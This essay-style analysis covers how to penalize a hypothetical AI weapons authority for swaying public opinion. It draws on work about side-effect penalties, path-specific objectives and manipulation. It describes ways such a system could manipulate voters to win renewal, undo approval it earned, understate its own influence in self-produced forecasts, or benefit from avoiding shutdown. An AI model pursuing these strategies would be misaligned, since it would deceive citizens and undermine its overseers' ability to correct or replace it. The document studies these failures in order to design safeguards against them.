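Repeating an argument might do less each time, because the people most open to it have already changed their minds. Baum and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second exposure to partisan news had a smaller effect than the first, and another in which repetition had no additional effect. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a study of 2,588 people who received either one or three messages about climate change, with follow-ups for up to ten weeks. Repetition made the effect last longer, but only in the short term.

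Baum and colleagues tried to measure accumulation. They surveyed people three times, a week apart, and showed them articles about legalising marijuana in one or both of the first two surveys. Although 7,393 people took part in the first survey, the researchers concluded that a reliable test of accumulation would need an unrealistic number of respondents. Two further experiments, on breaking up large technology companies, therefore tested only how long the effect of a single exposure lasted. Across the three studies, they found evidence that the effect of a short article or video can last about a week.

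Testing how pushes combine would take an unrealistic number of people. To learn whether the effects of two pushes add up, researchers need four groups, which receive the first push, the second, both or neither. With the same total number of people, this comparison has twice the margin of error of an ordinary two-group experiment. If the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by only half the effect of a single push, researchers need sixteen times as many people to detect that difference as reliably as they would detect the single effect. The designers of a penalty would want to know how hundreds of pushes combine.

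### A drift too small for a poll

The authority's influence might also build very slowly and never fade. Suppose it raises approval by 0.3 points a year. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way, so it would not reveal a single year's drift. After 30 years the drift reaches 9 points, enough to turn a 46–54 defeat into a 55–45 victory.

If sampling error were the only problem, eleven annual polls of 1,000 people would be just enough to detect the rise in approval. But to attribute the rise to the authority, the designers would also have to forecast what approval would have been without the authority, and that forecast becomes less certain every year.

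If opinion also changes at random by a typical two points a year, as in the earlier example of a forecast from the country's past, the uncertainty after n years is about

2 × 2 × √n points either way

After 30 years, the uncertainty is about 22 points, more than twice the induced shift of 9. The shift grows in proportion to time and the uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so the shift eventually exceeds the uncertainty, but only after nearly 180 years.

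The result depends heavily on how much opinion moves on its own. With random yearly changes of half a point, a drift of 0.3 points a year would exceed the uncertainty after about 11 years. Approval is therefore a poor measure of slow influence. A steadier quantity, such as how people rank security against privacy, would be better if the authority shifts it at a similar rate.

### Growing up under a political order

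Researchers can't run an experiment that exposes people to a political system for decades, but the division of Germany came close to one. East Germans spent 45 years under Communist rule, with the state running much of the economy and redistributing income on a large scale, while West Germans lived in a market economy. *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) compared East Germans with West Germans to estimate how Communist rule had affected what people wanted from the state.

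After reunification, East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference remained after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for economic incentives, such as poorer people having more to gain from redistribution. It was largest among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer. The two populations' preferences were converging, and the researchers calculated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

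That may have been optimistic. East Germans still favoured redistribution more than West Germans did 27 years after reunification, and the gap was closing more slowly than before. Evidence suggests that parents had passed on some of these preferences to children born after reunification.

To compare this with the chatbot experiments, suppose nine-tenths of the gap closes in 40 years. The share surviving each month, r, would then be about 0.995. Under the simple formula, a monthly push that faded this slowly would produce a long-run shift of more than 200 points on a 100-point scale, so the formula no longer makes sense at that value. If r is 0.42, as in the British experiment, the same formula gives less than 2 points. The choice of evidence can therefore change the predicted shift by a factor of more than a hundred.

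The German comparison is a limited guide to an AI authority. Around three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall closed the main escape route in 1961. If those who left liked state intervention least, some of the later difference came from who stayed rather than from people changing their minds. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the system affected preferences. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, mentions teaching the virtues of Communism in schools as one possible cause. But East Germans also worked in state firms and relied on state services, whereas a weapons authority would control far less of people's lives.

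The East German regime also lost power despite its influence. It collapsed after large protests in 1989, but East Germans' preference for an active state outlasted it by decades. A ruler can evidently shape what people expect of government without winning their approval, so a penalty based only on approval would have missed most of this influence.

A reform of Chinese schools gives a narrower test. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues studied new politics textbooks that provinces introduced between 2004 and 2010. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared students from the same province who had started high school just before and just after the change. Because provinces made the change in different years, the researchers could separate the effect of the textbooks from national trends. Students who had used the new textbooks viewed China's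 governance more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended, but the evidence on behaviour was mixed.

This study identifies the effect of schooling more clearly than the German study, because the students lived under the same government and differed mainly in their textbooks. But students at one of the country's most selective universities may respond differently from other young people, and some may have given the answers they thought the state preferred. The researchers also questioned them only a few years after they had used the textbooks, so the study shows that a government can shape attitudes through a curriculum, but not whether the effect lasts into middle age.

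### Voters with no earlier opinions

A society's opinion can change even if no adult ever changes her mind. Suppose everyone votes from age 18 until she dies at 78, with equal numbers at every age. Half of those who were adults when the authority was founded approve of it, and they never change their views. Among people who turn 18 later, 68% approve. Each year, one-sixtieth of the electorate dies and a new group replaces it, so approval rises by

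(68 − 50) / 60 = 0.3 points a year

The drift is the same as before, but researchers who surveyed the same people every year for 30 years would find that nobody's opinion had changed. A penalty based on changes in individual opinions since the founding would be zero, even though approval had risen by 9 points.

The authority did not cause all of the new voters' 68%. These voters may have grown up in a richer or more dangerous country, and some would have approved of inspections anyway. To separate the natural shift from the induced one, the designers need to know what these voters would have thought if they had grown up without the authority. Carroll and colleagues could start from a user's initial preferences, but people born under the authority have no opinions from before its influence. Their parents' opinions are a poor substitute, because children often disagree with their parents for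 ordinary reasons and the authority may have influenced the parents too by then.

Eventually the comparison society would also contain different people. An authority that closes laboratories and prevents attacks changes where some people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few decades, many citizens of the actual society would have no counterpart in the comparison society, and the reverse. Individual changes could not be measured or averaged for these people, but the designers could still compare the average opinion or the distribution of opinions in the two societies.

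The table combines the invented electorate with the steady drift and the uncertain forecast.

| Years since the founding | Induced shift (points) | Uncertainty of the forecast (points either way) | Voters who turned 18 under the authority | Voters born under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 8 | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 17% | 0% |
| 30 | 9 | 22 | 50% | 20% |
| 60 | 18 | 31 | 100% | 70% |

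By the time people born under the authority make up a large share of voters, the forecast of what they would otherwise have thought is nearly worthless.

Replacing the authority wouldn't immediately end its influence either, because people who grew up under it may keep their opinions for life and pass some of them on, as some East Germans apparently did.

### Short and long horizons

Most of the practical arguments favour a short horizon. After one year the forecast is still fairly good, most citizens remember life before the authority, and the designers can change a system that has done something wrong. A penalty that arrives after 30 years is little use for training, because the designers will have replaced the system several times by then and won't know which of its thousands of decisions caused the shift.

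But a short horizon gives too much weight to influence that fades and too little to influence that lasts. In the 2026 study, a survey straight after the conversation would have found a shift of 12.9 points, but only 1.9 remained by the follow-up. The slow drift would have reached only 0.3 points after a year. A penalty based on the first year would therefore count the conversation as 43 times worse than the drift, even though the drift would eventually have the larger effect.

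It also matters whether the designers restart the count after each renewal vote. If voters have lived with the authority for four years and their legislators decide to keep it, the designers could treat opinion at that point as a legitimate new baseline. However, the authority may have influenced the opinions that led to its renewal, and restarting the count would permanently exempt that influence from the penalty.

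With the slow drift, starting again also removes most of the penalty. Suppose the designers add up the distance from the baseline at the end of each year for 28 years, or seven terms. With the original baseline, the total is

0.3 × (1 + 2 + … + 28) = 122

If they start again every four years, each term contributes 0.3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 3, and the total is 21. A rule that ignored shifts smaller than three points, to allow for polling error, would reduce the total to zero, because the drift reaches only 1.2 points before each restart.

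Discounting has a similar effect. Designers of AI systems often give later results less weight, partly because they are harder to predict. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, a shift in year 30 counts about 5% as much as the same shift in year one. Someone who will be voting in year 30 could reasonably object that manipulating her is no less serious because it happens later.

A possible compromise is to estimate long-term effects from short-term results, as in the surrogate index, a statistical method that Lin and colleagues mention. The designers could measure the shift after a few months, estimate how much of it will last, and base the penalty on the predicted total. This would penalize the authority more for lasting influence without a 30-year wait. But the prediction depends on the survival rate, and using 0.9 instead of 0.95 would halve the estimated long-run shift.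 Researchers would also need long-term data to learn which early changes last, and nobody has such data for an AI authority.

The renewal term seems the most defensible horizon for a penalty on approval, since approval matters most to the authority when legislators vote. The designers should keep the original baseline for as long as they can forecast it, and add a separate long-run check on values. Even so, a four-year penalty could detect only large shifts, because the forecast is uncertain by eight points either way, far more than a drift that adds 1.2 points in a term.

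A direct rule may work better than any time horizon for limiting influence on children. The legislature could forbid the authority to write school textbooks or run youth programmes, and inspectors could check compliance without forecasting anyone's opinions. Children would still hear about the authority at home and in the news, so the rule would remove only part of its influence on them.

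## What would the penalty encourage an AI authority to do?

Suppose the designers have solved every measurement problem, so they know what citizens think of the weapons authority and what they would have thought without its influence. Training then favours whichever behaviour scores highest, including some that the designers did not intend.

In a hypothetical country, 60% of citizens support having such an authority when it starts work. Without its influence, support would fall by 1.5 points a year as memories of the last attack fade, reaching 45% after ten years.

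### Three baselines

A robot fetching a box may break a vase on the way because its instructions don't mention vases. Researchers call this a side effect and try to discourage it with a penalty of the same form as the one considered here. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated the choice of baseline from the choice of distance, and used small grid-based simulations to show that a poor baseline can reward strange behaviour.

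The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system starts work. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot penalized for any irreversible departure from the starting state scores higher if it takes the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, a term statisticians use differently, to mean spillovers.

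The weapons authority's starting state is 60% support. If it leaves opinion alone, support falls to 45% and it is penalized for a 15-point shift that it didn't cause. To avoid the penalty, it has to campaign hard enough to add 15 points, which is the influence the designers wanted to prevent. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) offers a test for this fault, which is to set the reward for the task to zero and check whether doing nothing still scores best. The penalty fails this test because the authority would still campaign even if it had no task to carry out.

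Adding a second baseline doesn't help much. The original penalty for recommenders used both the user's initial preferences and her natural ones. Suppose the authority's penalty weights equally how far support ends from 60% and how far it ends from 45%. The two distances add up to 15 percentage points wherever support ends between those figures, so the penalty is the same at 45% as at 60%. The authority then has reason to aim for 60%, because that serves its mandate better.

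This incentive disappears if the penalty compares opinion with the course it was predicted to take without the authority, because the authority can then let support fall to 45% without being penalized. Researchers who study side effects call that predicted course the inaction baseline. In the 2020 tests, an agent rewarded for keeping future options open took the sushi about once per episode, and adding an inaction baseline stopped the agent from taking it.

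The penalty can encourage an AI authority to undo the support it gains by doing good. Suppose it prevents an attack in year three and support ends the decade at 53% instead of the predicted 45%. The extra 8 points count as an induced shift, even if they are well deserved, and the authority is penalised for them until support returns to the predicted course. It has already received the reward for stopping the attack, so it can now raise its score by becoming less popular. It might close a few well-liked laboratories on flimsy grounds, or publicise its mistakes and keep quiet about the attack. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, then puts it back to avoid a penalty for changing what would have happened without the robot.

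Since popularity also helps the authority win renewal, it gains from giving up the 8 points only if the penalty on them outweighs their value at the next vote. That balance depends on timing. If the authority is penalized every year but needs support only every fourth year, its best policy may be to shift opinion in its favor just before each vote and let the effect fade afterwards.

Some offsetting is desirable. An authority that has published a misleading report should correct it, even though the correction undoes its own earlier effect. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues suggested using the task reward to separate good cases from bad ones. If the robot earns a reward for every moment the vase is intact, and not just for the rescue, it has no reason to put the vase back. Similarly, the authority could be rewarded for each year without an attack. This would discourage it from undoing the peace,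 but not from undoing the approval that came with it, because approval isn't part of the mandate. Rewarding approval as well would give the authority a reason to seek popularity.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a system which keeps earning reward after finishing its task also gains from not being switched off. An authority that faces renewal votes already has too much incentive to stay in operation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans regard offsetting as an unsolved problem. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that reversing an old change can do serious harm, because people may have based decisions on it. For example, a company might have built a laboratory in a residential district because residents trusted the inspectors.

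Comparing the authority with a human inspectorate would reduce the problem, but an authority that outperformed the inspectorate would still score higher if it hid the difference.

A forecast that is right only on average creates another bad incentive. Suppose the penalty is based on a forecast of 45% support, but a war abroad would have raised support to 55% without the authority's help. The authority can then reduce its penalty by pushing support down ten points. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room where a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. They want the robot to leave the visitor alone when that happens, and to avoid breaking the vase the other nine times. The penalty should therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

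The designers could instead use a stepwise baseline. Each year, they would estimate how support would develop from its present level if the authority exerted no further influence. The authority is then penalized for the 8 points once, in the year it prevents the attack, and has no reason to lose them later.

The table compares the baselines, assuming that every effect lasts and that the natural fall of 1.5 points a year continues. The starting-state and predicted-course columns give the distance after ten years. The stepwise columns give the sum of ten yearly distances.

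| What the authority does | Final support | Starting state | Predicted course | Stepwise | Stepwise, ignoring yearly shifts under 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves opinion alone | 45% | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Campaigns steadily to hold support | 60% | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Prevents an attack and gains 8 points | 53% | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Prevents the attack, then sheds the 8 points | 45% | 15 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

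### Many small pushes

In the table, the steady campaign incurs a penalty of 15 under both the predicted course and the stepwise baseline. Support would have fallen by 1.5 points each year, and the campaign offsets that fall. Over ten years, these offsets add up to 15 points, which is also the final gap between 60% and 45%. If the penalty is proportional to the shift, restarting the comparison each year only spreads the same total penalty over the ten years.

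A threshold changes this, as it did when the count restarted at each renewal. Under the stepwise baseline, each push of 1.5 points falls below a threshold of 3, so the authority can campaign forever without penalty. The same campaign crosses the threshold in its second or third year if it is measured against the predicted course.

Squaring the shifts, which makes influence on a few people count for more, has a similar effect. Measured against the predicted course, the penalty for the campaign is 15² = 225. In ten yearly steps it is 10 × 1.5² = 22.5, and in 120 monthly steps it is less than 2, so the penalty shrinks as the influence becomes more gradual.

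Even a proportional penalty misses part of the authority's effect when an early push changes how opinion develops later. Suppose the authority adds four points in each of its first two years, partly by giving exclusive stories to a friendly newspaper. Support reaches 65%, and the newspaper then keeps it there unaided. The authority is penalized for 8 points, although support after ten years is 20 points above the predicted course. Because the newspaper would keep campaigning even if the authority fell silent, the stepwise baseline includes that campaigning in the society's own course.

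Researchers have a partial remedy, which is to compare two forecasts at each step, one in which the system takes its planned action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from now on. The authority would then incur a penalty for the newspaper's later effect before that effect occurs. But the designers would again need to forecast years ahead, which the stepwise baseline had seemed to make unnecessary.

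Penalizing an agent in advance also weakens its incentive to correct what it has done. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards would save the vase but wouldn't reverse the penalty, so the agent leaves it open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the beginning.

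A penalty that ignores the direction of a shift can give an authority a higher score for leaving a false belief uncorrected. Suppose the authority publishes a misleading report that raises public support by ten points. It is penalized for a ten-point shift. If it later issues a correction, support falls ten points below where it would have stayed, and the authority is penalized for another ten-point shift.

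"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard of harmlessness. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a motorway, where doing nothing means a crash. Suppose citizens rely on the authority's weekly safety bulletin, and stopping it suddenly would alarm them enough to cut support by ten points. Every routine bulletin would then count as a ten-point increase in support.

The predicted course is probably the best of the three for a political authority. An authority that deliberately makes itself unpopular will attract attention and lose votes, whereas a slow campaign that stays below a stepwise threshold might go unnoticed for decades.

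### How much should the penalty weigh?

The usual objection to forbidding large shifts, rather than penalizing them, is that a ban also rules out useful actions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot making an omelette. If the robot is forbidden to do anything irreversible, it can't break the eggs. A penalty lets it break them when the reward is large enough, but still discourages it from breaking a vase to save a few seconds. However, a large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty for any amount of political influence.

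Some invented numbers show how this works. Closing a dangerous laboratory adds 5 to the authority's score and unavoidably moves opinion by one point. A campaign moves support by 15 points and raises the chance of renewal from 60% to 90%. Let V be the value that the score places on another term of enforcing the ban, and λ the weight on each point of shift. Then

closing the laboratory pays if λ < 5

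campaigning pays if 0.3 × V > 15 × λ, or λ < V / 50

The designers want the closures without the campaign, so they need a weight between V/50 and 5. If V is 150, any weight between 3 and 5 works. If V is 250 or more, no weight works, because one strong enough to stop the campaign also stops the closures. For any weight the designers fix in advance, a large enough V makes the campaign worthwhile.

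V is likely to be large, because the ban is meant to prevent attacks that might kill millions and winning a term now makes later terms possible. The shift needed to win can also be much smaller than in this example. If shifting eleven voters in a thousand turns near-certain defeat into near-certain victory, the campaign gains almost all of V for a shift of 1.1 points. With V at 150, the penalty weight would have to be above about 136 to prevent the campaign.

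In practice, researchers find the weight by trial. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. A common procedure is to start high and reduce the weight until the system does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. With V at 150, a designer who tried weights of 10, 6 and 2 would see the authority close nothing at the first two and campaign at the third. Smaller steps would find the safe range in a simulation, but a trial on a real country takes years. Naiff and Goel add that designers may not recognise when they have left the safe range, since the system may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't.

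Capping V would keep a usable range open, at least when votes aren't close, but the authority would then treat a catastrophe as no worse than an outcome at the cap. A fixed limit on the shift would hold however high the stakes, but it brings back the omelette problem. An authority that had used up its allowance by doing good work would have to avoid any further success that the public might notice.

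A heavy weight on the penalty also affects which kind of influence the authority chooses. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of its waste, whatever the waste contains. It picks the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release a larger amount of harmless gas. An authority penalized for the size of a shift faces a similar choice. Publishing its complete inspection record might move opinion by five points, while quietly threatening two hundred journalists might move it by one, so the threats would incur a smaller penalty.

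### If the authority supplies the estimates

We have assumed so far that the estimates are accurate and independent. If the authority produces them itself, it can reduce the penalty either by influencing people less or by reporting less influence than it has.

The authority may not even need to report anything an auditor could call false. The true comparison figure is 45%, but if the ten-year forecast is uncertain by 13 points either way, as in the earlier example, 58% is within the margin. An authority that chose 58% would report a shift of 2 points instead of 15. With a weight of 4 and V at 150, the campaign gains 45 and should incur a penalty of 60. Using the authority's figure, the penalty is 8, so the campaign goes ahead.

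In the general problem Naiff and Goel describe, a system estimates its own impact using its own model of the world, and it scores higher if that model understates the impact. They compare this with reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that calculates its reward. They think the incentive may be stronger here, because a distorted model also helps the system achieve its goals in the real world. In 2023 they found little research on how this problem affects such penalties.

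The authority could produce biased forecasts without deliberately lying. If designers train its forecasts and its behaviour on the same score, training will favour versions whose forecasts happen to err in ways that raise that score. Reading the authority's internal reports for signs of dishonesty would not reveal this bias.

The obvious remedy is for a separate body to make the forecast before each term begins, using data the authority can't alter. This loses some information, since after ten years the authority will probably know more than anyone else about how citizens respond to it. The authority could still submit evidence, as long as it doesn't set the forecast.

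### Whose judgement counts when judgements change?

All these calculations treat distance from a baseline as the thing to avoid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper led by Carroll, asks the more basic question of what a system should aim for when it can change the preferences of the person it serves.

AI developers usually train a system on a single reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the system might do. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" a person can be in. A cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. The same action can therefore score well under one state's reward function and badly under another's.

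The main example is Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now values exposure at −100. After the first exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. If the system scores every step by Bob's view at the time, repeated exposure gives these totals:

one step: −100

two steps: −100 + 100 = 0

three steps: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

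Leaving Bob alone scores 0, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

The paper proves a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without the change, influencing the person yields more total reward over a long enough horizon, however much reward is lost at the start. The expense of a campaign therefore may not deter an authority with a forty-year mandate.

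A short horizon removes some of these incentives, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that longer horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate people. But a short horizon can also leave out harms that appear later. Clickbait raises engagement at first but erodes trust later, so a system scores higher by avoiding it only if its horizon is long enough to include the effects of lost trust. An authority with a short horizon might exaggerate each success for the same reason.

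Asking Bob doesn't settle what the system should do. Before his preferences change, he would want it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but afterwards he would want it always to show them. The numbers don't settle it either, because the same figures could describe a reluctant child who comes to love piano lessons, which many parents would approve of.

The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts.

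| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | The system gains by changing Bob even if it acts only once |
| The person's at the start | Her early preferences are locked in, and the system may still change her |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help her improve on that course, and may still change her |
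| The person's at each moment, provided her preferences stay on their natural course | Often only inaction qualifies |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged set of preferences | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still move her away from it |
| Every set of preferences she could have, each with a veto over anything worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

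The preference-shift penalty is closest to the fourth row, where the paper places the 2022 work. A system could gain by changing someone even while serving their natural preferences. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would never pursue it unprompted and would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his natural preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable. Similarly, voters might want weekly inspections of every laboratory and come to detest them after a few years. An authority scored on what those voters would have wanted without it would continue the inspections.

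All eight rules either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. This finding rests on small examples built to expose faults, so it shows that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. It also doesn't rule out a ninth rule that avoids both problems. But the examples assume that the system knows everyone's reward functions and how they change, so better measurement would not remove the problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026) agree that without an assumption about which of a person's changing preferences should count, the system has no single right answer to find.

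The paper suggests that the same model could describe a whole society's changing preferences. Applied to a society, the cautious rules become even stricter. The public could come to want the authority abolished, and the last rule would give that possible public a veto.

### Removing the reward for influence

A penalty is meant to outweigh the authority's incentive to influence people, but it leaves that incentive in place. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the incentive.

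They start by drawing a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. For the weapons authority, one route runs

action → laboratories closed → score

and another runs

action → public support → renewal → further years of enforcement → score

A system can have an incentive to control something only if its actions can affect its score through that thing. The method removes the effect of the authority's actions on public support, but only in the model that calculates the score. That model replaces actual support with the support that would exist if the authority had taken some default action.

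In the campaign example with V at 150, we can suppose the campaign costs 2 to run. The chance of renewal is 60% if support is 45%, and 90% if support is 60%.

| | No campaign | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.6 × 150 = 90 | 0.9 × 150 − 2 = 133 |
| Score with support held at 45% | 0.6 × 150 = 90 | 0.6 × 150 − 2 = 88 |

Under the second score, the campaign wastes 2, even if V is a million. No mandate is valuable enough to justify the campaign under this rule, because the rule doesn't set a penalty that the mandate's value could outweigh.

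In a demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and scores 10. An agent trained with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long route and scores 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route. An authority trained this way would likewise use any popularity it happened to have, but would gain nothing by seeking it.

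For a whole society, the method's main advantage is that it tolerates bad estimates. If the designers estimate support at 55% instead of 45%, the authority will plan for the wrong chance of renewal, but it still won't gain by campaigning, as long as its actions can't change the estimate. An authority that supplied the estimate itself could restore its incentive to campaign, so someone else should do this job too.

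Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure how much of an effect travels along a chosen route. To use the method, the designers have to calculate this in a simulation or add assumptions. They must also find every route. Public support helps the authority recruit inspectors, for instance, so a diagram that left out recruitment would leave an incentive in place. If the designers later retrained the authority on its real record, including the votes it had won, they would again reward it for popularity.

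### Influence as a by-product

An authority with no incentive to change opinion may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for "delicate" states, such as political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. But the method is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but doesn't break when used as a mallet.

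Their own recommender test simulated users who become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

Similarly, suppose frightening warnings about hidden laboratories bring in enough more tip-offs from the public than plain ones to add 10 to the authority's score. The authority issues the frightening ones, and support rises by 15 points as a by-product. The designers could treat fear as a delicate state too. But if they excluded every effect that passes through people's minds from the score, no warning would add to it, because people send tip-offs only when they become concerned. The authority would also lose its reason to explain a closure or correct a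 false rumour, unless the mandate required it to.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions, though they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. Their suggestion is plausible for one recommender among many, but less so for a permanent national institution that millions of people hear from and that has no rival to contradict it.

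*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* divides manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Path-specific objectives deal with incentives, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that they also bear on intent. That paper distinguishes an incentive, which depends on whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something, from an intention, which concerns the reasons behind the policy a system actually chose. In its formal account, a system can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a route from the system's decisions to its score, so cutting the route also rules out the intention. Cutting the route does not make a citizen frightened by the system any less frightened.

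An objective that ignores fewer of the system's effects might have smaller drawbacks. *Human Control* (2023) discusses "causal indifference", which prepares a system for a possible shutdown instruction without giving it a reason to influence whether the instruction comes. The system optimises for a weighted mixture of worlds with and without the instruction, and ignores its own effect on the weights. The paper describes this as a special case of a path-specific objective.

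The designers could fix the chance of renewal at 60% when scoring the weapons authority, whatever the polls showed. The authority would then gain from preparing a good handover and from preparing for another term, but not from swaying the vote. A vote is also much easier to identify in a diagram than a state of mind. Public cooperation would still count, so the authority would still have a reason to explain itself and some reason to court popularity.

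Designers could add a preference-shift penalty to deal with the by-products, and it would no longer have to outweigh the value of another term. The frightening warnings gain 10 and move support by 15 points, so a weight above about 0.7 would deter them, well below the weight of 5 at which closures stop.

But the penalty makes the score depend on public opinion again. If it measures opinion against the predicted course, an authority that prevents an attack would again gain by shedding the approval it had earned. It would also now have less to lose by doing so, because popularity no longer improves its chances of renewal. A stepwise baseline avoids that problem if the penalty is proportional and has no threshold, but it still leaves the friendly newspaper unpenalized.

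## What use are estimates too weak to train on?

After one four-year term, the forecast of what public support would have been without the weapons authority is uncertain by about eight points either way. That is too imprecise to train an AI system on, but a legislature might still use it to decide when to send in auditors, because how accurate an estimate has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong.

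### Training, blocking and alerting

Training needs the most accurate estimates, because it searches for whatever behaviour scores best, and one way to score well is to benefit from a mistake in the estimate. Suppose the designers compare 1,000 versions of the authority, which really shift opinion by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 3. If they keep the version with the smallest estimated shift, it will typically appear to shift opinion by about 1 point but really shift it by about 8. It came first partly because it influences people less and partly because the error happened to favour it. If the true shifts and the errors both follow bell curves,

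share of the apparent improvement that is real = V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of the true shifts and W the variance of the errors. Here the share is a half. If the errors were twice as large, it would be a fifth.

Repeated trials would average out random errors, but a forecasting model tends to make the same mistake whenever it is given the same behaviour. If it leaves out local radio, every version of the authority that works through local radio looks harmless. Public support also makes the mandate easier to achieve, and the score rewards achieving it, so the best-scoring version may be one that shifts opinion a great deal by a route the model omits.

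A review body could instead use the estimates to check proposed actions one at a time, which only requires each forecast to fall on the right side of a limit. Suppose the authority asks to broadcast its laboratory closures on television, and the body blocks anything with a forecast shift above 5 points. If the broadcasts would really shift opinion by 8 points and the forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 3, the body has a 16% chance of wrongly approving them. But if the authority can submit ten reworded proposals, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 82%. Unlimited resubmission would therefore select for proposals whose effects the forecast underestimates, as training on the estimates would, but more slowly.

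The harm done by blocking something by mistake also matters. Delaying a television series does little harm, but a dangerous laboratory needs to be closed promptly. Weak forecasts may therefore be good enough to justify blocking publicity, but not enforcement.

Error matters least when an estimate is used as an alarm, because an alarm only prompts people to look more closely. Investigators can then read the authority's messages, check its list of closures and interview journalists, none of which depends on the original estimate. A false alarm wastes their time but doesn't lead anyone to change the authority.

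This advantage disappears if the designers start training on the alarm. Suppose they replace any version that sets it off and keep the first one that doesn't. If every version they try is manipulative and the alarm misses 16% of them, they will eventually keep a manipulative one. The designers should correct the cause that the investigators find rather than try new versions until one doesn't set off the alarm.

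### An annual survey as an alarm

Suppose an independent body asks 1,000 citizens each year whether they support unannounced inspections. It forecasts this year's figure from last year's and raises an alarm if support is higher than the forecast by more than a set threshold. As in earlier examples, opinion changes at random by a typical 2 points a year. Each survey has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the typical error in the comparison is

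√(2² + 1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 3 points

The table shows how often different thresholds produce false alarms and missed shifts.

| Threshold | False alarms in 40 years without manipulation | Chance of missing a sudden 6-point shift | Chance of missing a sudden 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6 | 16% | 1% |
| 6 points | 0.9 | 50% | 9% |
| 9 points | 0.05 | 84% | 37% |

Now suppose the authority uses manipulation to raise support by six points in four of the 40 years. With a threshold of 6, the alarm catches two of the four on average and gives about one false alarm. With a threshold of 3, it catches 3.4 on average and gives about six false alarms. The lower threshold leads to about six more investigations and catches one or two more manipulations. Since an investigation might occupy a few auditors for some months, while a missed manipulation might win the authority another term, the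 lower threshold seems better.

A larger survey helps up to a point. With 10,000 respondents and a threshold of 3, the annual chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a six-point shift both fall from 16% to 8%. Surveying every citizen would reduce both only to about 7%, because opinion would still change at random.

The alarm doesn't show why support rose. A war abroad, a prevented attack, or intimidation that makes people hide their opinions could set it off. Not knowing the cause was a serious problem for a penalty, but investigators can look into it. They would still miss the slow drift of 0.3 points a year, because it raises the annual chance of an alarm only from 16% to 18%.

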